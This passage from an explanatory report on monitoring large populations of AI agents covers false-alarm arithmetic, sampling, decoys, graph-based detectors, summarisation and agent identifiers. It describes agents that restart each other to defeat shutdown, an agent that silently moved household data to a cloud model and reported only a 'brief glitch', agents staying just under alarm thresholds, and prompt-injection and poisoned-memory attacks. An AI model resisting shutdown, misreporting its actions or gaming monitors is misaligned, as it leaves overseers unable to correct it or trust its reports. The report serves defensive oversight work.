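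Checking fewer actions saves more tokens. In the same study, simple rules selected which actions the model examined. After the researchers tuned the rules and the model's instructions together, token use fell to 14,600 per run and the false alarm rate halved to 5.9%, but the detection rate also fell to 72.8%. With the untuned rules, the detection rate was only 37%.

### Why most alarms would be false

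Suppose a monitor checks 100 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm took a minute to check, checking them all would take more than 200 people a full working day.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer break-ins. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, 58% of the alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded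 that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system. Studies of industrial control rooms suggested that operators would lose faith in a detector if even half its alarms were false, and the ARPANET engineers had switched off their memory check for much the same reason.

Test results can make a monitor look far more useful than it would be in practice. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026) caught 95.4% of rogue cases with a false alarm rate of 5.6%, and 60% of its alerts were real. But 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, and if only one case in a million were, about one alert in 59,000 would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that test sets generally contain far more harmful cases than ordinary use does, and that the acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many alerts people can review. Ten reviewers who each check 480 alerts a day can handle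 4,800, so if agents took 100 million actions a day, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 21,000.

A second monitor that examines only the flagged actions can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it passes on 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. About half the remaining alarms are then real, and one person could check them all in under three and a half hours. The second monitor could also be much more thorough, since even if each of its checks cost a hundred times as much as one of the first monitor's, the total bill would rise by only about 10%.

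The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the monitors make mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026) considers how often the second monitor repeats the first one's mistakes. If it repeats 1% of them, about 1,100 false alarms remain instead of 100. If it repeats half, about 50,000 remain. Repeated mistakes also weaken longer series of checks. In one calculation in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), half the work is initially wrong and each of five checks catches 70% of errors. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the work that passed all five would be correct. With a moderate correlation between them, 95.3% would be correct, which means about twenty times as many errors.

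*Agentic Security* goes further and argues that two prompts to the same model amount to a single, slower detector. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggests that this is too strong. It describes a two-stage check that uses the same model and almost identical prompts in both stages. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions that the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, so letting the same model think for longer cleared about 95% of the false alarms.

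The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%, although Anthropic had only 52 real cases to test. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a monitor checking 100 million actions a day would still raise 400,000 false alarms. Claude Code can tolerate that rate because nobody has to read most of the alarms. The agent receives a refusal with a reason and looks for another way, and a person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms are therefore much less of a problem when responding to them takes little effort. A false alarm that stopped the insurer's agent from shutting off the water during a leak would be expensive.

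All these rates also depend on people agreeing about what counts as harmful. Turan gave the same 125 actions to three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45.

### Inspecting a sample

Instead of checking every action, an inspector could examine a random selection of agents thoroughly. If the inspector examines a fraction f of the population, each bad agent has a chance of 1 − f of escaping. The chance that all k bad agents escape is (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of finding at least one is:

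1 − (1 − f)^k

If the inspector examines 0.1% of the agents, the results are as follows:

| Bad agents | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

In a population of 10 million, a 0.1% sample means 10,000 inspections. To have a 95% chance of finding a group of ten, the inspector would have to examine 26% of the agents, or 2.6 million.

Random inspection is therefore a good way to discover a flaw in a whole product line or an infection that has spread as widely as Mirai did. But an inspector who finds a group of 3,000 this way will have found, on average, only three of its members and will still have to trace the rest.

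Repeating the inspection helps if the agents keep misbehaving. With a fresh 0.1% sample every day, the chance of finding the group of ten rises to 26% after a month and 97% after a year. That might be soon enough to catch agents that slowly overcharge their owners, but not agents that misbehave only once, such as by opening a door.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad agent they examine. If they noticed only 13.6% of problems, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of detecting the group of 3,000 would fall from 95% to about a third.

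Inspectors can do better by concentrating on the agents that could do the most damage. If 1% of the 10 million agents can open doors, the same 10,000 inspections would cover a tenth of them, and if ten of those agents were bad, the chance of finding at least one would be 65%. The other 9.9 million agents would go unexamined, including any that pass the family's calendar to an agent that can open doors.

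### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Random sampling is much less likely to catch harm that shows up only when two agents' records are compared. If an inspector examines 0.1% of agents at random, the chance that the sample includes both agents in a particular pair is about one in a million.

Complete records can also mislead if different people read separate parts of them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an apparently hypothetical customer service operation in which three groups of agents have separate monitors. General support passes 13% of its cases to technical specialists, compared with the usual 12%. The specialists pass on 19%, compared with 18%, and the account managers' figures look normal. None of these figures would look worrying on its own, but 18% of cases are being passed back and forth between the groups, and the agents are handling 40,500 interactions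 instead of the expected 12,150.

Someone can also deliberately split a harmful task among several agents. Research that Anderson cites has found that monitors can miss such a task when they read each agent's record separately.

A safety property can fail for a group of agents even if it holds for each one, because it may depend on something that no single agent controls. Suppose the wiring in a house can carry 8 kilowatts, and five agents may each switch on up to 2 kilowatts of appliances. All five can obey their limits and still overload the wiring by drawing 10 kilowatts. Somebody who knew about all five could prevent this by limiting each agent to 1.6 kilowatts, but then no agent could run a 2-kilowatt heater, even with everything else off.

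Other properties are harder to check one agent at a time. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. In an invented example of how this might happen, two agents each shut down when told to, but each also has the job of restarting the other if it stops responding. If the owner switches off the first, the second restarts it, and vice versa. Each agent would pass a shutdown test on its own, but the owner would have to stop both at once.

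A group may also do things that none of its members can. METR found that the agents on OpenAI's message board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, which others often divided and passed on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Someone reading one of their transcripts might see a request from another agent without learning that it was part of a much larger plan.

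Agents working together aren't always more capable than agents working alone, though. Anderson reports that in an Anthropic experiment, cooperating agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working alone with the same number of tokens. Tests of single agents may therefore predict a group's performance well on some tasks and very poorly on others, and the developer can't tell which without testing a group.

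Anthropic partly addresses this problem by checking work when one Claude Code agent hands it to another. The receiving agent treats the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a monitor that saw only the receiving agent would wrongly classify the work as authorised by the user. The check therefore runs before the handover, while the user's original request is still visible, and again when the result comes back. Anthropic can do this because it can see both agents, but in the rented house, the landlord's provider cannot see what the electricity supplier's agent was told to do.

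The law has a similar problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act assumes that each AI system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that companies have clearly separate responsibilities. Agents fit these assumptions badly, because several companies may share responsibility for one agent and its behaviour can change as it works. They also argue that occasional checks by regulators are poorly suited to software that acts continuously. The companies behind the twelve agents could all meet their obligations without anyone examining how the agents behave together.

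### Gaps in the record

A monitor also needs to receive the record in time to act on it. In Zhan and colleagues' home testbed, an average of about 117 milliseconds passed between an agent's command and confirmation that the device had responded, and 95% of the 150 trials took less than 152 milliseconds. By their estimate, a door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move and a motorised valve one to two seconds, so a monitor could in principle intervene before either had finished. An electronic relay switches in under five milliseconds, which is too fast for a monitor to intervene.

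The timing test used a light rather than a lock. With a lock, the monitor would have less than 0.4 seconds to reach a decision. A fixed rule such as "never unlock the door when nobody is home" could work that quickly. A person could not, and a remote model that first had to read several thousand tokens probably couldn't either. The monitor therefore has to check commands to fast devices before they are sent.

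The record can also stop altogether. When the researchers switched off the WiFi on the phone running one of the agents, the agent took 35.7 seconds to regain contact through a backup connection. Almost all of the delay came from the network, since the messaging software could reconnect in about nine milliseconds. During the blackout, the agent could neither receive commands nor send records. If it had unlocked a door just before losing contact, the monitor would have found out more than half a minute later. An attacker who could disrupt the WiFi could create such a gap deliberately.

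The last blind spot appeared when the researchers sent the phone's agent more sensor data than its local model could handle. The software switched to a cloud model without notifying anyone, sending household data outside the home. The pattern of messages between the agents did not change, so a monitor would not have noticed an interruption, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers could see what had happened only because they were also recording network traffic, which showed the phone looking up the cloud provider's address.

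## Monitoring the population as a whole

The network traffic that revealed the phone agent's switch to a cloud model contained only a request for an address and none of the agent's reasoning. Such limited data becomes more useful when it covers thousands of agents, because an operator can then see how many requests arrive each minute, how similar the agents' actions are, and which agents exchange messages. Nobody has to read each agent's record, so the monitoring work can grow much more slowly than the number of agents.

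### An alarm on the total

Suppose the heat pump maker counts the requests that its fleet sends in the first minute after seven each morning. On nine working days the counts, in order of size, are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,005, 1,010, 1,020, 1,030, 1,040 and 4,000. A faulty update caused the last one. The maker could set an alarm as follows:

1. Take the middle count, which is 1,010.
2. Work out how far each count is from 1,010, and take the middle distance, which is 20.
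3. Multiply 20 by 1.4826, which turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation on ordinary days, about 30.
4. Sound the alarm if a count is more than three times this above the middle count: 1,010 + 3 × 1.4826 × 20 ≈ 1,099.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a detector for groups of agents. The rule is useful because one bad day hardly affects the threshold. If the maker had used the average plus three ordinary standard deviations, the 4,000 would have raised the threshold to about 4,300, and a second flood of the same size would have gone unnoticed.

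If ordinary counts follow a bell curve, the alarm will go off by mistake about once in 740 counts, or once every three years with one count each working day. Applied to every minute of the day, the same rule would give about two false alarms a day. Using four standard deviations instead of three would reduce that to one every three weeks, but would raise the seven o'clock threshold to about 1,129.

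The monitor receives one number a minute whether the fleet has a thousand pumps or ten million, so a larger fleet takes hardly any more work to monitor. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the number with. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of nine days of public activity on Moltbook, found clear daily cycles that reflected the owners' time zones, so a count taken at seven in the morning should be compared with counts from the same time on other mornings. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents drift as they interact, which makes a fixed baseline useless.

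A baseline computed from recent counts will also rise if an attacker increases traffic slowly. If traffic grew by 1% a day, each day's count would be only about 5% above the median of the previous nine, and the alarm goes off only at almost 9%. Traffic could double in ten weeks without setting it off. Keeping a second, older baseline would catch this, but it would also cause some false alarms when the fleet grows for ordinary reasons.

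According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a spike in messages between agents may mean that they are stuck in a loop, while slower messages may mean that one agent is overloaded. A rise in the share of tasks that need a person's help is an early warning that the agents are getting worse at their work.

### Synchrony and variety

A total can stay the same even if every agent contributing to it behaves differently. If half the heat pumps stopped sending requests and the other half sent twice as many, the count at seven o'clock would still be about 1,010.

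The size of the swings contains information that the average does not. In the earlier example of 100,000 agents making an average of 100 requests a second, the standard deviation was about 10 if the agents were independent. An operator who measures 32 can turn the formula around to estimate the correlation r between any two agents:

r = (measured variance ÷ (n p (1 − p)) − 1) ÷ (n − 1) = (1,024 ÷ 99.9 − 1) ÷ 99,999 ≈ 0.00009

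Someone comparing two agents' logs would not notice a correlation this weak, yet it has tripled the swings in demand. The calculation requires only the total demand and the number of agents. It doesn't show which agents are acting together or why. A daily cycle in demand would produce the same effect, so the operator should measure over short periods at the same time of day.

An operator can measure variety by calculating how often two agents picked at random took the same action. If a fleet divides evenly among four heating settings, the figure is 25%. If 97% of the agents choose one setting and 1% choose each of the others, it is 94%. The calculation needs one counter for each kind of action, however many agents there are. The figure would also rise on a cold morning, when many agents turn up the heat, and it would fall if agents divided a harmful task among themselves.

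The period over which activity is totalled also matters. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on Moltbook, shows that many coordinated episodes lasted less than 24 hours and that a small share of the agents accounted for much of the activity. A daily total for the whole site could easily hide such an episode. *MoltGraph* also cautions that ordinary community organising can look the same in the records, so it treats a detection as a sign of risk rather than proof of intent.

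*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests screening markets for suspiciously stable patterns in prices, bids and resource use. Honest sellers with the same costs can also have stable prices, so a positive result is a reason to run a proper test for coordination.

### Telescopes and decoys

All these counts require access to a service that the agents use. A network telescope, like the one that recorded Mirai's spread, monitors a block of unused internet addresses and needs no access to the devices. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so any traffic they receive is worth recording.

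Suppose the block covers one address in a thousand and an infected device tries five random addresses a second. The telescope will record an attempt from that device every 200 seconds on average, and the chance of recording none in an hour is less than one in 60 million. Multiplying the number of recorded attempts by a thousand gives an estimate of all attempts on the internet. The amount of data to record grows with the number of infected devices, not the number of healthy ones.

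A network telescope misses malware that works from a list of targets instead of searching at random. It also counts addresses rather than devices, so the raw count can be far higher than the number of infected devices, as it was for Mirai.

Agents built on language models rarely try random addresses. They find one another through links, messages and public lists of tools, so the equivalent of an empty address is a decoy placed where agents look. The decoy could be a false password in a document, a lock on the home network that doesn't control any door, or an agent that reads its messages but never acts on them. Such an agent could record self-spreading instructions of the kind Papadopoulos and colleagues studied.

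If 1% of the agents in a population are decoys and an infection spreads through random contacts, it has a 63% chance of reaching a decoy within 100 contacts and a 95% chance within 300. In a population of 10 million, 1% would be 100,000 decoys. With only 1,000 decoys, the infection would need about 30,000 contacts to have a 95% chance of reaching one. At four contacts per infected agent, that is about 7,500 infected agents, or less than 0.1% of the population. An operator who is content to discover an outbreak after it has infected that share of the population therefore doesn't need more decoys as the population grows.

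Decoys also produce few false alarms, because very little harmless activity reaches them. Some will still occur, for instance when an agent lists every device in the house. An agent that can recognise a decoy will avoid it. An honest agent might install a decoy tool and rely on it, so the tool has to be harmless.

Public lists are a source of data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents. These tools show some of what agents can do, but not what they actually do. The study suggests that later work should track agents' share of payments, how much those payments cluster in time, and how correlated they are.

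### Where to put a few sensors

Suppose an operator can afford only two sensors for a network and has to use records of six past outbreaks to choose where to put them. A sensor on the messaging hub would have detected outbreaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. One on the north router would have detected 1, 2 and 3, and one on the south router 4, 5 and 6.

The greedy method picks the best single place, then repeatedly adds the place that improves the score most. Here it picks the hub, which detects four outbreaks, and then either router, which adds one more. The best pair is the two routers, which detect all six, so the greedy method reaches five-sixths of the best possible score.

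The greedy method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. Suppose the best set of k sensors would detect more than the operator's current set does. Adding all k of them would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy method picks a place at least as good as that one. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the remaining gap, and k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap. This limit is 25% for two sensors and rises toward 37% as k grows.

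Leskovec and colleagues (2007) applied this result to contamination in water pipes and to stories spreading among blogs. The result holds if all sensors cost the same and each new one adds less as the set grows. The second condition is usually met because sensors overlap. Choosing ten places out of 10,000 takes at most 100,000 trials against the recorded outbreaks, whereas testing every possible set of ten would take more than 10³³.

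The guarantee is that the chosen sensors will detect at least 63% of what the best ten sensors could, which might be very few outbreaks. The method also requires a map of the network and a record of past outbreaks that resemble the next one.

Christakis and Fowler (2010) tested a way to detect outbreaks early without mapping the social network. They followed flu among 744 Harvard students in 2009. They had chosen some of the students at random, and the others were people whom the first group had named as friends. The epidemic reached the friends about two weeks before it reached the random group.

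Following a random link between agents tends to lead to one with many contacts. If half the agents in a population have two contacts and half have ten, the average is six. But five-sixths of all links lead to an agent with ten, so an agent found by following a random link has an average of 8.7 contacts. An operator could therefore find well-connected agents to monitor by picking a few hundred agents at random and looking up the last agent each one contacted. The number needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

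Monitoring well-connected agents gives early warning only if each contact adds to an agent's risk, as it does with flu and did with the fault at AT&T. In Watts's model, an agent fails once a certain share of its contacts have failed, so agents with many contacts are the hardest to bring down and would give warning late. If a bad update makes every copy of a design fail at once, no choice of agents to monitor gives any warning.

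### Detectors that use the interaction graph

Several research teams have built detectors that try to identify which agents in a group an attacker controls. Most start from an interaction graph, a map with agents as points and their messages as links. Software converts each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A graph neural network then updates each agent's list by mixing in the lists of the agents linked to it. Each round of mixing adds information from one link further away, so after three rounds the list reflects agents up to three links away. The detector uses the final list to score the agent.

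The detectors differ mainly in what they treat as suspicious. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks, while BlindGuard learns only from normal behaviour. XG-Guard (*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025) summarises the theme of the group's current conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. This method adapts well to new topics, but if an attacker has already persuaded most of the group, it may score the honest agents as the most suspicious. *SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a language model to judge behaviour against written policies, and people check the results to reduce false alerts.

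The timing of messages helps separate attackers from their victims. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a case with eight agents, three of them attackers. The attackers had risk scores of about 1 from the start. The five honest agents started at 0, but the attackers' influence had raised four of them to between 0.62 and 0.93 by the third round. Anyone looking only at that round could have blamed seven agents. The system traced the messages back to each agent's earliest harmful one and identified all three attackers and no one else.

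Shi and colleagues try to detect an attack before the message carrying it arrives. Their detector adds the message to a simulated copy of the group, estimates how its effects would spread, and compares the result with normal runs. In a trial with six agents, an attack changed each agent's state by at most 3% but the group's state by 52%. They take this as evidence that small local changes add up. But if the group's state is a sum or average of its members' states, it can change by such a large percentage only if the members' normal states mostly cancel out, so part of the effect may come from how the change is measured.

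In the main tests, with eight agents and three attacks, the detector caught 99.0% of poisoned-memory messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful. If three in eight messages were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. Across four kinds of attack, 34.6% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 16.5% with XG-Guard, and 5.4% with the detector.

These results probably depend on agents taking turns in fixed rounds. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in groups that worked in rounds and in groups where each agent acted when it had something to do. The paper's own detector, AcMAS, reads the numbers inside each agent's model as the model writes, and flags an agent whose numbers are far from the normal pattern. It doesn't use the graph. Each cell below gives the share of compromised agents a detector caught, then the share of honest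 agents it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Attack | Agents in rounds | Agents at their own pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Disguised prompt injection | 82% / 20% | 55% / 45% |
| G-Safeguard | False tool results | 78% / 26% | 49% / 50% |
| G-Safeguard | Poisoned memory | 81% / 22% | 51% / 48% |
| BlindGuard | Disguised prompt injection | 63% / 30% | 42% / 52% |
| BlindGuard | False tool results | 59% / 35% | 37% / 56% |
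| BlindGuard | Poisoned memory | 62% / 32% | 39% / 55% |
| AcMAS | Disguised prompt injection | 95% / 4% | 94% / 5% |
| AcMAS | False tool results | 93% / 6% | 92% / 7% |
| AcMAS | Poisoned memory | 95% / 4% | 94% / 5% |

In tests where agents worked at their own pace, as household agents do, BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than compromised ones. The exact figures deserve some caution because the comparison comes from the AcMAS paper and the graph detectors' results varied widely from run to run, but the drop in detection performance is too large to ignore.

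AcMAS is limited in a different way because it needs access to the model's internals. The owner of a MimiClaw board that calls a Claude or GPT model has no such access, so only the model's provider could use this method. Even with a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would flag about 500 agents in a healthy population of 10,000 every time it ran. Xu and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could gradually shift what the detector treats as normal.

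Both teams tested groups of up to 80 agents, far fewer than a city's worth of household agents. Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS was over 97% accurate in groups of 8 to 80. Shi and colleagues tested groups of 20, 50 and 80, and their detector let fewer attacks succeed than XG-Guard did at every size.

The computation needed to process every message is one obstacle to larger tests. If every agent can contact every other, 80 agents have 3,160 possible links, while 10,000 have about 50 million. If each has only ten contacts, 10,000 agents have 50,000 links, which is manageable. AcMAS avoids the problem by scoring each agent separately, which takes about three milliseconds per response.

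As a population grows, there may also be new problems to detect. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a population of collaborating agents can start to grow uncontrollably once it passes a certain size, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. The model is not meant as an exact prediction, but if it is right, a safe trial with 80 agents would be weak evidence that 80,000 would be safe.

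This is hard to check from existing research. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that only 18 gave an exact number of agents. In 42 of the evaluations, the group's membership never changed, whereas agents in a real neighbourhood join and leave when people buy heat pumps or move house.

### Summaries of summaries

Hierarchical summarisation lets a person investigating an alarm start with one page. A model condenses each batch of agents' records into a short summary, then condenses batches of those summaries, and so on. With batches of 20, the records of 8,000 agents become 400 summaries, then 20, then one.

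The cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the number of levels grows very slowly. If each agent takes 217 actions a day and each action takes 30 tokens to record, 8,000 agents produce about 52 million tokens a day. At the GPT-6 Luna price given earlier, reading them once costs about $5 a day, while checking every action separately would cost about $1,160 a day.

Summarizing saves work by leaving out details, some of which matter. If a model keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail has only a 51% chance of surviving three levels of summaries. Details that matter only in combination are more likely to be lost. For example, one agent's record may show that it shared the family's calendar, and another's that it unlocked the front door. Each looks harmless on its own, so a model that reads them in different batches has no reason to mention either. If records are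 assigned to batches at random, these two have about a one in 420 chance of being in the same batch.

Batching records by house would bring the two records together, while batching by product would be better for finding a flaw in one manufacturer's design. An operator can do both for twice the price, but has to know in advance which connections might matter. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes 45 customer service agents that were divided by department. Their monitors missed the cases that were being passed around in loops.

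Summaries can also be wrong. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, warn that a supervising model, like other checkers, can share the biases of the agents it watches. An attacker may also have put instructions for the summarising model in the records it reads.

Reid and colleagues recommend summarisation tools for overloaded reviewers, but cite no measurement of what the summaries lose. Two of their other suggestions would help measure this. Operators could plant known faults in the records and count how many appear in the top-level summary. They could also ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished piece of work, then check which handovers the reviewers missed. As a further precaution, some facts could bypass the summarising model. If each handover records the sender, recipient and task in fixed fields, ordinary software can pass these to reviewers unchanged.

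### Who can observe enough agents

Each of these methods needs someone who can collect the data. In the rented house, the router handles traffic from every agent on the home network, but most of it is encrypted, and the electricity supplier's agent runs elsewhere. The heat pump maker has the full records of one agent in each of thousands of houses. A model provider receives the text that many owners' agents send to its models, but nothing from agents that use a competitor's models or run their own. Payment companies have a narrower range of data, but it covers agents from different homes, manufacturers and model providers. Reid and colleagues note that with Mastercard's Agent Pay, the merchant and the banks involved can recognise that an agent made a purchase.

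When one organisation governs all the agents, it can build the graph and the alarms itself. Its main problem is dividing the work among departments without leaving gaps.

In a federation, no member can observe the pattern formed by everyone's agents, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared platform collect combined measures from all members. In their example of a marketplace where sellers' agents have learned to keep prices high, the sellers exchange no messages, but the matching price rises appear in the platform's records. Collecting these measures requires members to agree in advance on what data they will hand over.

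Reid and colleagues conclude that open environments have, by default, neither a point from which to observe the whole population nor an operator to monitor it, because no platform sits between the agents. Network operators and model providers each see part of the population, but nobody has the job of combining their views. A partial view can also mislead, as it did when OpenAI unknowingly deleted its own agents' message board. Reid and colleagues mention voluntary monitoring by many organisations and statistical methods that work on incomplete data, and describe both as early-stage.

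Creating a vantage point would carry privacy and security risks. A company that knows when every heat pump, door lock and car charger in a street is active also knows when each family gets up, goes to work and leaves for a holiday, even if it never reads a message. Yang and colleagues point out that wider visibility makes it easier to detect attacks and trace their source but concentrates sensitive information and control in the monitoring system. An attacker who broke into that system would gain both the information and the control.

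Sharing patterns instead of records exposes less data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection without sharing customers' data. Another method is to add a random error to each total before releasing it. If the error is typically ten or twenty, nobody can tell whether a particular family is in the count, and a jump of 5,000 is still obvious. But the error also hides a group of ten compromised agents.

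### When agents adapt to the alarm

An alarm can also stop working because the agents adjust to it. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue this about large markets of interacting agents, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They expect that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing their transactions enough to avoid an automatic halt.

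In the heat pump example, the alarm goes off at 1,099 requests. Agents that knew this and could observe the load might add requests each morning until the total reached 1,090, and the alarm would never go off. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent whose work is interrupted whenever it goes too fast could learn a safe speed by trial and error.

This is a prediction rather than a finding, and it concerns advanced agents. A small local model might not be able to work out a threshold, but a small agent can call a frontier model, and a human attacker can work one out for any agent. Reid and colleagues describe a related risk, that agents trained on a monitor's scores may learn to evade the monitor, and they advise keeping those scores out of training.

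Tomašev and colleagues propose that monitors use changing, undisclosed metrics, as financial auditors do, and that the market withhold details of its monitoring from every agent in it. If the heat pump maker secretly drew a new threshold each morning, anywhere between 1,050 and 1,150, agents that push the total to 1,090 would set off the alarm on 40% of mornings. The maker would have a 92% chance of catching them within five mornings. It would also get about nine times as many false alarms, because the threshold would sometimes be close to an ordinary morning's count.

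A monitor's criteria become less secret over time, because each agent that sets off the alarm gives the others a clue about what triggers it. Changing what the monitor measures, as well as the threshold, would make these clues less useful.

The proposal also makes the monitor harder to hold to account. A family whose heating slows down because its agent allegedly broke an undisclosed rule can't check whether the agent did. A marketplace that also sells its own products could set the hidden rule to suit its own agents, and the other sellers would have no way to prove it. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have authority to investigate and intervene. They also warn that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could capture the central monitoring system and disable it or use it as a weapon. They call for ways to keep the monitors accountable but don't specify any.

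Each morning, the heat pump maker could publish a coded fingerprint of that day's threshold that doesn't reveal the number, then release the number a month later. Owners could then confirm that the maker hadn't changed the rule after the fact. They still couldn't tell whether the rule was reasonable, so someone independent would have to know it in advance, and others would have a reason to bribe that person.

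## Identifying, disconnecting and retiring agents

When an alarm on a whole population of agents goes off, somebody still has to find the agent responsible and stop it. Suppose the teenager in the rented house has given the home-built agent a tool for ordering food. The agent reads a web page that contains a prompt injection, schedules a new job for itself and starts sending the grocery service an order every second. The service's monitor raises an alarm within a minute.

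The grocery service can see the house's internet address, but most of the twelve agents share it. Blocking the address would also cut off the service's own agent, which opens the front door for deliveries.

### Which agent is it?

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running copy of an AI system should carry an ID. The ID contains a unique string of characters, called the identifier, and facts that might help somebody decide whether to deal with the agent, such as its past incidents or which agent created it. In the simplest scheme, the identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the copy. The heat pump's agent in the rented house might have the identifier "heatpump-4:88213".

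A service can refuse an agent's full identifier if only that running copy has gone wrong, or every identifier that begins with "heatpump-4" if the fault is in that design. Engineers have often been vague about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), an account of recent discussions at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet.

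Chan and colleagues describe how an ID could help stop a malfunctioning agent. In their example, an agent meant to give its user recommendations starts spamming discussion forums and overloading websites. Each site blocks the ID and uses the information in it to notify the deployer, the company that runs the agent. After several complaints about the same ID, the deployer investigates and can shut the agent down. Without an ID, each site could still cancel the agent's access key, but the agent could move on to other sites, and nobody would connect the complaints.

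This works poorly for the teenager's board, which has no deployer. Chan and colleagues leave open how to handle agents that people run themselves. They suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, but don't work out the details.

Agents that create other agents are also hard to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that stopping one agent may require stopping all its helpers, and that there is no reliable way to tell when an agent has created a helper. An agent's ID can name the agent that created it, but a user can break that link by manually copying one agent's instructions into a new agent.

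Whoever receives an identifier must also be able to tell which agent it refers to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If the home router labelled the board "agent 7", the grocery service would not know which agent that was. With a global identifier, the grocery service, the bank and the model provider could all refer to the same agent.

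They could also combine what they know about the agent's owner. Flanagan gives the example of somebody who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. This request reveals much more than a record of visits to airline websites would.

One compromise is to link an agent to a person without publishing the person's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary would keep the name and release it only when needed, for example for legal action. The teenager could then stay anonymous to the grocery service until the orders caused real damage. But the intermediary would hold a valuable list of who owns which agent, and somebody would have to decide who may consult it.

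The same work proposes safety certificates for agents, but gives a cautionary example from the web. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

### What a signed message proves

Anyone can copy an identifier, so the grocery service needs a way to check that the message came from the agent it names. A digital signature does this with a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

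Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a draft standard for signing agents' requests to websites:

1. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log, slow down or block requests under that address.

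A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at the address signed the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, that the agent is harmless, or that its owner approved the request. Checking signatures wouldn't catch the prompt injection in the example, because the real agent would sign every order.

An agent can also abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. If a provider uses one address for all its customers, a website that blocks that address will block all of them.

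An eavesdropper might reuse a signature. The simplest signatures cover only the website's name and the agent's web address, so someone who captured a request for the grocery service's price list could attach that request's signature to an order. Agents can prevent this by signing more of the request, including its contents. The draft also recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

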